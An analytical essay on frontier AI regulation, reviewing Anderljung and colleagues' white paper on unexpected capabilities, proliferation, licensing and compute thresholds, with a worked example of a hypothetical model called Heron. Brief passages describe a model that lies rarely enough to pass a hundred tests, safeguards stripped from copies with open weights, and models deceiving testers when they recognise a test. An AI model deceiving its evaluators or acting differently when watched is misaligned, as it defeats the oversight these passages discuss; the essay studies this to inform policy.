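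This is the strongest of the five cases, because it involves a large language model that spread in full, within days and against its developer's terms. It is weaker as evidence of theft, because Meta was already sending the files to approved applicants and nobody needed to break into its systems. Hawley and Blumenthal put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. The white paper's table includes no break-in at an AI company. Anderljung and colleagues relied on past thefts of other valuable digital assets to support that concern.

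Taori and colleagues built Alpaca from the smallest version of LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained LLaMA on them for three hours. Generating the data cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The total of under $600 leaves out the much larger cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had paid.

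Copying a larger model in this way transfers less capability than the comparison suggests. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained similar imitations of ChatGPT, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitations did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes worse, on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its knowledge, and raters without expertise missed the errors. Anderljung and colleagues cite this research in a note to their table, where they say that the method fails to match the larger model, although they credit Alpaca with "similar capabilities" in an earlier note.

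Imitation worked much better on a single narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained an imitation model on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual test, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. A dangerous ability might be similarly narrow. To copy it, however, an imitator would have to get many dangerous answers from the original model despite its refusals and its developer's monitoring. The imitator would also need a good model to start from, so copying depends partly on what other developers have released.

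DeepMind built its own model, Gopher, and took only the general approach from GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the dataset that DeepMind assembled for it from web pages, books, news and code. DeepMind appears to have developed Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but did not announce it until December 2021. The case shows that a rule binding one company would not have kept GPT-3's abilities from a competitor, and that outsiders may learn of a reproduction a year late. It does not show those abilities reaching criminals, who could not have paid for such a training run.

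AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, dates from November 2020. Two years later, outside researchers released OpenFold, a similarly capable system. On a set of 90 protein structures, *OpenProteinSet* reports an average score of 73.8 for a version of OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, close enough to count as a successful reproduction. But the researchers had used AlphaFold 2's parameters to generate part of the training data, because training everything from scratch cost too much.

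DeepMind had released code for AlphaFold 2 by then, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that it had withheld the code and data for training. The two years are therefore how long outsiders took to learn to train such a system. People who only wanted to predict protein shapes could do so earlier. Like StyleGAN, AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system, so only three of the five cases concern language models.

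Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the cases were not necessarily typical and that some were beneficial or benign. The times should not be averaged or compared directly, because they start from different events. But they suggest that a finished model can spread within days once outsiders have the files, while reproducing one takes months or years and considerable skill or money.

Anderljung and colleagues called open release a potentially important public good that lowers costs, helps academic research and makes it easier for the public to hold developers to account, but they asked for more restraint with frontier models. They compared this restraint to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has had time to fix it. Hawley and Blumenthal also acknowledged that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that concentrating AI in a few companies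 could entrench them.

### How the problems compound

If a developer does not know all of a model's abilities, its safeguards have to cover harms that nobody has identified. This is hard because developers design refusals and filters around the kinds of request they want to block, but a request that draws on an unknown ability may look ordinary. The developer could block whole subjects, such as all advanced chemistry, but this would worsen the trade-off between good and bad uses by turning away many more harmless users.

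More testing reduces the unknowns but does not eliminate them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying in its article *AI governance challenges part 1*. If the model lies in one conversation in a thousand and the tests resemble real conversations, it has about a 90% chance of passing all hundred, yet it would lie about a thousand times in its first million conversations.

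Proliferation makes a late discovery much more serious. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer may not learn how important it was to keep control of a model until someone has released, reproduced or stolen it. The developer needs to know the model's abilities to decide whether to release it openly, but often discovers them only through wide use. Letting people use the model on the developer's own computers first allows time for such discoveries. No fixed waiting period is certain to be long enough, though, since a user found the "solidgoldmagikarp" fault years after GPT-3 was first deployed. Theft can also cut the period short, and a thief could even take a copy saved partway through training, before the developer has finished testing.

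Proliferation also weakens safeguards directly. Taori and colleagues had added a content filter to their public demonstration of Alpaca and watermarked the model's output, but acknowledged that people with the model's parameters could get around both. A regulator can therefore learn little from the refusal rate on the developer's own service about a copy that someone else has altered.

### An ability discovered after six months

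Suppose a developer releases a model in January, after tests that found nothing alarming. In July a user connects the model to a new tool and discovers that the two together can find serious weaknesses in software that many power stations use.

In one version of the case, the developer serves the model through an API (application programming interface), so customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the replies. The developer can confirm the report and, if it has kept records, search six months of requests for signs that anyone else has found the ability. It can then block the relevant requests, restrict connections to outside tools, and require customers to prove their identity. If these steps aren't enough, it can withdraw the model that day and go back to an older one. It can also warn the software's makers privately and tell the public only after they have fixed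 the weaknesses.

This response cannot undo an earlier attack or take back answers that users have saved. A new filter may fail, as earlier ones did, and records help only if the developer can recognise misuse in them. Withdrawing the model can itself be dangerous if, for example, a hospital depends on it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would cause serious harm, unless robust measures were in place. The developer must also be willing to lose revenue.

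Suppose instead that the developer released the same model with open weights in January. By July, an unknown number of people have copies on their own machines. The developer has no record of their requests and cannot change or switch off their copies. It can stop distributing the model, publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but anyone who wants the dangerous ability can keep the January version. Responsible users need a public warning to know to take care, but the warning would also tell people who want the dangerous ability what their copies can do.

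Defenders would then have to work outside the model, mainly by repairing the software before attackers exploit it. Openness could help them, because more people would have been able to study the model, and one of them might have found the ability in March instead of July. That would give the software's makers four more months, though the copies still could not be recalled. The cost of running the model would also limit who could use it.

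Alpaca and LLaMA illustrate this comparison on a small scale. Taori and colleagues switched off Alpaca's public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, among other reasons, but the code and instructions for reproducing the model stayed online. Meta could file takedown requests for LLaMA, but in June Hawley and Blumenthal still described the model as available to anyone in the world. They concluded that, at least at that stage, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively than open ones.

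### Solving one problem at a time

If testers could list every ability of a finished model, including those that later tools would add, regulators could leave most models alone and concentrate on the ones known to be dangerous. They could no longer cite precaution to justify rules for models that only might be dangerous. They would still have reason to regulate the dangerous ones, because a developer who knows that its model can help design a weapon may release it with weak safeguards or have it stolen. Governments regulate explosives for similar reasons, even though the dangers of explosives are well understood.

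If safeguards became fully reliable, even against abilities nobody had discovered, a surprise in a model behind an API would do little harm. The safeguards would also have to withstand tampering by anyone with a copy of the model, or they would fail once the model proliferated. Another developer could still build a similar model without them, so the state would have reason to make them compulsory, a much narrower task than judging the dangers of each model. But a complete solution is hard to imagine, because no safeguard can reliably tell a fraudster from a fraud-prevention trainer when both send the same request.

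If models never left their developers' control and competitors could not reproduce them, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability after release could correct the problem for every user at once. Regulators would have few companies to watch and could rely more on monitoring and recall. They would still have to deal with harm done before the discovery and with developers that ignored warning signs. The case for testing before release would be strongest for harms that a recall cannot reverse, such as the spread of a new pathogen.

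## Which regulatory tool each problem was meant to justify

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier AI, gather information about its development, and make sure developers follow the standards. They discussed four ways to secure compliance: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can fine developers, a licence to deploy a model, and a licence to develop one. They presented these measures together as a response to all three problems and wrote much less about which problem justifies which measure. This matters because someone can accept that models have unexpected abilities and still doubt that a government should license them.

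### Regulating the model instead of its uses

Many of the AI rules that governments had adopted or proposed by 2023 applied to particular uses, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models. If nobody knows that a model has a dangerous ability, nobody can predict who will use that ability, and that person may not work in a regulated sector. A hospital inspector might check a chatbot's advice on drug doses, and a banking regulator might check how it treats loan applicants, but neither has a reason to test whether it can help someone grow a pathogen at home. Criminals and hostile states are also much harder to regulate than hospitals and banks.

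This inference from unexpected capabilities holds because all these users share one model, so checks on the model can cover abilities that fall outside every sector. In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Anderljung said that all three problems were reasons to regulate models before the point of use. Rules on use can still help. He and his co-authors called sector rules valuable, and they wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which would help no matter which model a criminal had used.

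A footnote adds an argument about liability. Someone who builds a narrow system to find toxic molecules intends the result or can at least foresee it, so it is fairly easy to hold that person liable. The developer of a general model may not have known that the model could do the same. Existing law is therefore weaker when an ability is unexpected. A legal duty to look for dangerous abilities would close part of this gap, because a developer that skipped the search would be at fault even if it didn't know about the ability.

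Unexpected capabilities are also a reason to test models before release, which finds some of the abilities, and to monitor them afterwards, because new prompts and tools reveal or create others. Anderljung and colleagues drew both conclusions. A law could require testing and monitoring without requiring a licence, and let the company decide whether to release the model.

### Safety standards

To set standards, policymakers would bring together AI researchers, specialists in ethics and safety, academics and consumer representatives to agree on good practice. Developers would try out practices first, and the successful ones could become national and international standards, which governments could later make compulsory. Product-safety law in the European Union has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The law requires, for example, that a product be sufficiently robust, and a technical standard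 specifies what that means.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to fund research, provide academics with computing power and support independent auditors, mainly because no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities existed. The problem of unexpected capabilities supports this part of their case, because better tests would reveal more of what a model can do. The rest of their case is practical, since inspectors need an agreed standard to inspect against.

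Unexpected capabilities also limit what a standard can achieve. A ladder standard can state how much weight a rung must bear because the uses of ladders are well known. A standard for frontier models can list known dangers to test for, but for unknown ones it can only prescribe a way of searching, such as how many outside experts should examine the model and for how long. A developer could follow the standard faithfully and still miss a dangerous ability.

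Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that a rule written in 2023 could require little more of developers than working out what might be dangerous and doing their best to test for it. He worried that this vagueness would give developers too much leeway and lead to poor tests.

### Registration and reporting

The white paper's abstract lists registration and reporting together as a way to show regulators what developers are doing. But Anderljung and colleagues do not mention registration when they discuss this building block in detail. They describe voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports like American companies' financial filings, audits, and legal protection for employees who report dangers to the authorities. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek, two of the 24 authors, included model registration in a similar list in an article for the legal website Lawfare, but did not explain how a register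 would work.

The white paper argues that regulators who do not understand an industry may regulate the wrong things or make matters worse, which is as true of banking or fishing as it is of AI. It mentions proliferation only as a drawback of the reports, which would contain information that hostile actors want. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed, limit how long they kept it and show it to few people.

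Readers have to supply a more specific argument themselves. If officials know about a training run in advance, they can arrange for tests before release. If a user later discovers that the model can attack power stations, officials could use a register to find out whom to call and which similar models to check. But they can't learn from a register about an ability that the developer has not found. Unexpected capabilities are therefore a reason to require repeated reports, including incident reports, not just one filing at launch.

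A government can also have information without having the power to act on it. Anderljung and Korinek made this point about reporting duties that the United States had introduced by then. If the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do. Some existing powers might apply, such as the president's emergency powers and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair business practices, but none was designed for this purpose.

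### Certification and fines

Under voluntary certification, a company declares that it meets the standards or asks an outside body to assess it. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would spread good practice and build up organisations that a stricter system would later need. They thought it would probably not be enough for frontier models, but did not base that judgement on any of the three problems. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung gave competition as the reason, because it discourages companies from acting responsibly.

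The deployment safety and proliferation problems would have strengthened the case. A certificate can attract customers, but customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against cyberattacks or epidemics, whose victims are mostly other people. And one developer outside the scheme can undo the others' restraint by openly releasing a similar model.

A supervisory authority could make the standards compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues described powers that financial regulators already have, such as demanding documents, inspecting offices, publicly naming offenders and imposing fines. For the worst cases, they considered excluding a company from the market. Their example was a company that ignored the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, causing billions of dollars in damage.

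They argued for such an authority because penalties deter, and again did not connect the argument to a particular problem. The example fits the deployment safety problem best, since after a few such releases the danger would no longer be unexpected. How well penalties address unexpected abilities depends on what the authority punishes. A fine for causing harm has the same weakness as a lawsuit when the developer does not foresee the harm. A fine for skipping a test works regardless of what the test would have found, and the authority can impose it before any harm occurs.

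Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a supervisory authority penalises non-compliance after the fact, and they presented licensing as the more preventive approach. But the difference can be smaller. If the law requires developers to submit their test results 60 days before release and lets the authority order a delay, the authority can also prevent harm. The remaining difference is that if officials do nothing, the release goes ahead under supervision but has to wait under licensing. An argument for licensing has to show that this difference justifies the burden it imposes.

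### A licence to deploy

A developer would get a deployment licence by showing that it met specified safety standards, and would keep the licence only while it continued to meet them. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that companies were deploying fewer than a dozen such systems a year, so a regulator would have few applications to decide.

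The main argument for this licence is split between two parts of the white paper. In the section on licensing, Anderljung and colleagues contrasted prevention with penalties after the fact. In an appendix on definitions, they explained that they wanted to regulate the development only of models that could do harm so serious that later remedies would be insufficient. Together, these passages amount to the argument that the state should check a model before its release if it could cause harm that no fine or compensation can make up for.

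This argument rests on the severity of the harm, so it applies equally to a danger that everyone foresees. If tests had already shown that a model could design a pandemic pathogen, the case for requiring official permission would be stronger, even though the ability would no longer be unexpected. Unexpected capabilities create uncertainty about which models are dangerous, and that uncertainty is the reason to extend the licence requirement to models that only might be dangerous.

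Severity and uncertainty justify thorough testing before release, but a company could do that testing and make the release decision itself. The case for having an official decide also assumes that some companies would test too little or ignore bad results. Anderljung believed that competition would lead some companies to do this. That is a claim about how companies behave, so evidence about what AI models can do neither confirms nor refutes it.

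Proliferation is another argument for licensing, though it appears in the licensing section only in a footnote. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who told the Senate that the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and level of capability. The risk of proliferation is a strong reason to require permission before a company releases a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release, but a weaker one when the developer keeps the model behind an API and can withdraw it.

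These arguments do not amount to a design for a licensing system. Anderljung and colleagues did not choose an agency or set the standard a model would have to meet. *Certified Safe* (2024) reported that many people had proposed approval rules for frontier AI, but that nobody had yet set out a detailed scheme and assessed whether it would be feasible and effective.

### A licence to develop

Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative about a development licence, describing it as a possible complement to a deployment licence. Their first concern was that a model could be stolen or leaked before its release. They also pointed out that developers use models internally and test them on a small scale before releasing them widely, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Finally, a company might never release a model, and could instead use it privately to create valuable intellectual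 property to sell, in which case it would never need a deployment licence. Overseeing development would also show regulators what was coming and help them update their rules.

Theft is part of the proliferation problem. The points about internal use and unreleased models are closer to the deployment safety problem, since people are using the models, even if only a few. Anderljung and colleagues did not list unexpected capabilities among these reasons, but a footnote on testing links them to theft. Training can take months, and a dangerous ability may appear partway through, when a thief could already take a saved copy, so they suggested requiring tests during training.

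The argument from theft justifies strict security from the first day of training. An official can inspect a company's security before the model exists, without predicting what the model will be able to do. Most of the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues suggested also require no prediction. A developer would have to protect its models from theft, record safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run, and only the risk assessment involves a forecast. A supervisory authority could impose the same duties without a licence, but it might discover weak security only after a thief had exploited it.

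A deployment licence would miss a company's internal use of its model, but a law could close that gap without licensing training by counting large-scale use by the company's own staff as deployment. The main reasons to license training would then be the risk of theft and any harm the model might do while the developer was still training or testing it.

Anderljung and colleagues cited two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Officials know what the danger is in both cases, but nobody knows whether an untrained model will pose one.

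A government could also license the company instead of the activity, as Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he favoured a licence for each company that develops frontier models and another for each deployment, and probably also one for each training run, though he was less certain about the last. A company licence suits the unexpected capabilities problem better than permission for a particular run, because the official would judge from the company's record how thoroughly it tests its models, how well it guards them and how quickly it responds to surprises.

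### The tools and the problems side by side

The table labels a connection between a problem and a tool "stated" if Anderljung and colleagues made it and "added" if the reader has to supply it. It leaves out their general claim that the tools together address all three problems.

| Tool | Unexpected capabilities | Deployment safety | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Stated: good tests for dangerous abilities do not exist yet | Added: developers need an agreed level of safeguards | Added: developers need an agreed level of security |
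| Registration and reporting | Added: officials have to know about a model to arrange tests and trace it later | Added: incident reports show which safeguards fail | Stated, as a drawback: reports could leak |
| Voluntary certification | Added, as a weakness: a certificate covers only what someone tested | Added, as a weakness: the victims are mostly not the customers | Added, as a weakness: one outsider can release a similar model |
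| Supervisory authority | Added: fines can enforce a duty to test | Stated, in an example: repeated releases that help cybercriminals | Added: fines can enforce security but cannot recover a stolen model |
| Deployment licence | Stated: models need testing before release. Added: an official should decide on the results | Added: officials can check safeguards before the public has access | Stated, in the quotation from Matheny: powerful tools should not spread freely |
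| Development licence | Added: an ability may appear partway through training | Stated: people use models before wide release, and some models never get one | Stated: someone can steal or leak a model before release |

The deployment licence depends more on severity than on any of the three problems, but severity has no column because it is not one of them.

### What a passed test certifies

A deployment licence relies on test results, but Anderljung and colleagues themselves say that tests can miss dangerous abilities. If they are right, a licence provides less assurance that a model is safe. Anderljung acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that when skilled testers fail to draw out an ability, this is some evidence that the model lacks it, but not a guarantee.

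The strength of this evidence depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten new frontier models has a dangerous ability, and that testing detects it 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The tests detect 80 of those, and the other 20 get a licence along with the 900 harmless models. About 2.2% of licensed models are then dangerous, compared with 10% without testing. But if ten models get a licence in a year, there is still about a 20% chance that at least one has a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

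The detection rate is close to zero for an ability that nobody thought to test, so a licence is almost no evidence that the model lacks it. The calculation also leaves out risks that arise after release. If there is a 3% chance that, within a year, someone finds a tool or prompting method that gives a harmless licensed model a dangerous ability, the risk for each licensed model rises from 2.2% to about 5.1%. More than half of that 5.1% comes from changes after the test.

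Such a change can be mundane. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers can send to its model each hour. Programs like Auto-GPT, which used to stall when they reached the limit, suddenly work well and become popular. Journalists then reveal that opposition forces have used them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The model need not have changed since the company tested it, but a test under the old limit could easily have missed the danger.

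By January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek were describing the difficulty in stronger terms. The white paper had called models' abilities hard to understand fully "without intensive testing", but they wrote "even after intensive testing". They also proposed that developers of the riskiest systems present a safety case, so that the developer would have to convince the regulator that the risks were acceptable, instead of the regulator having to prove that the system was unsafe. Their reasons were the size of the risks and the industry's greater technical expertise.

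When a model's abilities are so uncertain, its approval can depend on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous will approve one with an undiscovered dangerous ability, but no capable model can pass if its developer has to prove that it has no dangerous abilities at all. A workable safety case has to meet a standard between these two, such as good evidence from a thorough search.

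Anderljung and colleagues dealt with the problem by making approval provisional. If testers found no severe risk but were still notably uncertain, the developer could release the model under close monitoring and with limits on who could receive its weights. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the lowest risk category. Until then, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment, for example every three months, and keep the legal and technical means to withdraw the model at short notice.

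This is a good answer for a model behind an API. The regulator does not have to assume that the tests are complete, and the permission lasts only as long as the evidence supports it. The developer can also take milder steps than withdrawal, and O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, limiting how much the model produces, filtering its outputs and prohibiting certain uses. In their scenario, the company brings back the old hourly limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

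A provisional licence does not work once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions on them. The licence therefore has to prohibit open release during the provisional period, but the same problem arises if the weights are released afterwards. According to Anderljung and Korinek, someone discovered the benefit of step-by-step prompting nine months after GPT-3 became widely available to researchers. A 12-month period would have been long enough in that case. But if a developer published a model's weights in month 13 and someone found a comparable technique in month 15, nobody could withdraw the model. The length of the period also matters less than how many people search for dangerous abilities during it, because a year of routine office use is weak evidence that a model cannot help with a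 weapon.

Monitoring has weaknesses too. O'Brien and colleagues warned that companies might have more data than they could analyse and that skilled attackers might evade detection. In their scenario, the company learns about the misuse from the press. They also expected companies to hesitate before restricting a model, because they can lose money and reputation and fall behind less careful competitors. A licence handles this hesitation better than a voluntary promise, because a regulator can suspend the licence without waiting for the company to act.

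Withdrawing a model after someone discovers a dangerous ability also fits poorly with the reason for requiring a licence. Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about harms that no later remedy could repair, and withdrawal is itself a later remedy. It prevents such a harm only if someone honest finds the ability first and reports it, and the developer acts before anyone misuses it. Most users are honest, which helps, but a person who wants a weapon will try prompts that most users never would. Withdrawal can prevent much of the damage from fraud, which builds up over many cases, but a single successful use of a pathogen may be enough to cause irreparable harm.

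Tests before release are most valuable for the few abilities that could do irreversible harm and that experts can name in advance, such as help with biological weapons. Monitoring and withdrawal can deal with many surprises that do limited damage. Neither approach offers much protection against an unforeseen ability that could do irreversible harm. A government that took this possibility seriously would have to slow releases or prevent some of them, and justify this as a precaution because no test result would support it.

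### When licensing would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggested they could cause large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether a licensing system was warranted and feasible at the time.

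Anderljung was more confident about licensing than some of his co-authors. He told 80,000 Hours that he would introduce it immediately if he could. He said he might prefer to wait a year if licensing were certain to arrive then, but he was not confident about this. One reason to wait was that better tests might exist by then, so the rules could specify which ones a developer had to run.

The demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with unexpected capabilities. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a government that waits for evidence may act only after a dangerous model exists, while one that does not wait will probably require licences for some harmless models. Anderljung and colleagues did not specify how much evidence would be enough. The demand can still be met if the evidence can come from earlier models. For example, if an existing model gives partial help with making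 a weapon, a government has a reason to require licences for its successors before anyone knows what they can do.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted investment in standards and tests before strict enforcement, because rules made too early could lock in poor requirements and even hold back safety research. Technical experts would have to help keep the requirements up to date. Governments could start encouraging standards and gathering information immediately, which would also help with the risks of existing systems.

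A regulator would also need expert staff, or it would depend on the companies it was supposed to oversee. Anderljung did not think the staff had to know as much as the companies. He told 80,000 Hours that American tax officials understand the tax code less well than investment banks' tax lawyers do, yet still keep the banks more or less in check. But tax officials work from a written code that both sides can read, while an AI inspector in 2023 had no equivalent and might have been looking for abilities that the company did not know about either.

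## The proposed safety standards and the compute threshold, applied to one model

Anderljung and colleagues drafted an initial set of safety standards, which the licences and fines they discussed would enforce. A developer would assess its model's risks, let outside experts examine the model, release it under conditions that match the assessed risk, and monitor it afterwards. Suppose these standards had become law by late 2023, when a company began planning a trillion-parameter language model called Heron.

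### Whether the rules cover Heron

Some of the duties start before training, so the company has to know by then whether the rules apply. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by the dangerous abilities they could have, but if abilities are hard to predict, nobody can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. They conceded in an appendix that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a model would meet it. Some of the co-authors preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any attempt to develop new and broad abilities, for instance by training a model with more compute than those already deployed.

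A definition based on dangerous abilities also gives a company a reason not to look for them if finding one brings it under the rules (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

The simplest alternative in the appendix is to cover every foundation model that uses more than a set amount of training compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues offered this as one option and made no definite recommendation. A developer can estimate a model's training compute with a standard approximation:

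C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. Heron has 10^12 parameters, and the company plans to use 1.7 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

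Heron is therefore just over the threshold, with about 340 times the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone.

A compute threshold relies on the overall trend of scaling, which is easier to predict than specific abilities. The company can't tell from Heron's total training compute whether the model will be able to design a toxin. But models trained with more compute tend to have broader and stronger abilities, so it is more likely that at least one of them is dangerous. The total is also objective, the company can calculate it in advance, and a developer that can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly associates a threshold above the current frontier, which it puts at 10^26,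 with new abilities that are hard to predict.

The exact figure is arbitrary, however. If the company uses 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, about 6% less data, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the rules no longer apply to Heron, although it would be nearly as capable. Suppose this shorter run fails partway and the company restarts it from a saved copy, repeating 5% of the work. If the repeated work counts, the total is 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP and the rules apply again. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such ambiguities, including whether to count the compute that another model used to write some of the training data.

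A regulator would also have to trust the compute figures that the company reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

### The same ability for less compute

Even a perfectly measured compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly this happens. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP to train.

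| Time since the original model | Halving every 14 months | Threefold a year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

After two years at the middle rate, a competitor could match Heron with a ninth of the compute, far below the threshold. If Heron had a dangerous ability, the competitor's model might have it too, but the rules would cover only Heron.

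The yearly rate is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they do anything dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also casts doubt on using a single rate, because the gains it measured depended heavily on scale. For very small models, at about 10^16 FLOP, it suggests that ten years of progress might have brought only a twentyfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain it attributes to Ho and colleagues. At 2023 levels of compute, most of the gain came from switching from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Developers can't make that switch again, so a steady average may be a poor guide to the next two years.

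Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the drift and suggested that a formula could lower the threshold automatically, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. The formula would be based on new models' scores on standard benchmarks, so nobody would have to guess the rate in advance. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years.

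They also considered using tested models as the reference point. If regulators had established that an earlier model lacked dangerous abilities, they could exempt any model they expected to perform worse. The exemption would grow as they tested more models. But performance is hard to compare before training. A planned model may use less compute than the tested one and still outperform it because of better data or a new algorithm. Regulators would need closely guarded technical details to judge which differences matter.

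A third suggestion concerns open models below the threshold. If a developer releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and somebody else trains it further with 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither party reached the threshold alone. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed minimal requirements for openly releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, or from 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP upwards. The requirements would also offset some of the drift, since one order of magnitude corresponds to about two years of threefold annual progress. They would not apply to a model available only through an API.

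### Whether the threshold should fall or rise

Later analysts mostly worried that a threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and 2 had used more than 10^26. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower figure by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed the higher one. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded from a similar analysis that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise the threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says the 10^26 threshold should rise so that it affects only a few systems.

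A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, lists as one option a rule covering all models within one order of magnitude of the largest. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to cover a fairly stable number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on which danger it is meant to catch. If experts know that models as capable as Heron can help someone make a pathogen, that danger remains even when larger models exist, and the threshold should fall as building a model with that ability takes less compute. If the concern is unknown abilities, the models that most need attention are those that go beyond anything testers have examined. These use more compute every year, so the threshold should rise. A regulator concerned about both could require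 full testing near the frontier and a narrower check for known dangers below it. It could also stop checking for some known dangers as defences improve, since Anderljung and colleagues expected the meaning of "frontier" to change with society's ability to protect itself.

### Before and during training

Heron is above the threshold, so the company has to follow the standards. Anderljung and colleagues described some practices that would suit most foundation models and stricter ones they expected for frontier models in the near future. The stricter practices include experiments on small versions of Heron to predict its abilities. If the results are worrying, the company could change its plans, test more often during training, or delay training until it has met certain safety and security milestones.

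Another of the stricter ideas is to avoid large jumps in ability. A standard could cap a new model's training compute at some multiple of that used for the most compute-intensive model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. Anderljung and colleagues did not suggest a multiple. Suppose the limit is ten, and the company's last model, which testers consider safe, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heron uses 5.1 times as much, which is within the limit. But if its training method is three times as efficient, the adjusted jump is about fifteenfold, and the company has to train an intermediate model first.

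A limit on jumps between models is one of the few standards aimed directly at unexpected capabilities. GPT-3 had no intermediate version to show how its skill at addition developed. Smaller steps would give testers more chances to notice an ability while it is still weak. But an ability could rise sharply within a single step, and each intermediate model costs money and is one more model that could be stolen. Adjusting the limit for better algorithms also depends on the uncertain rates in the table above.

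While Heron is in training, the company tests saved copies for dangerous abilities. The stricter practices also include strong protection against theft, an internal audit team, and the best available methods for training Heron not to deceive its testers when it recognises a test.

### Two assessments and an outside check

When training ends, the company assesses which dangerous abilities Heron has or could have, and how controllable it is. To assess dangerous abilities, testers define a behaviour they do not want, such as persuading someone to commit a crime, and try to elicit it in various ways. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were safe to run, cheaper, easier to automate, more consistent between models, and less dependent on the individual tester's judgement.

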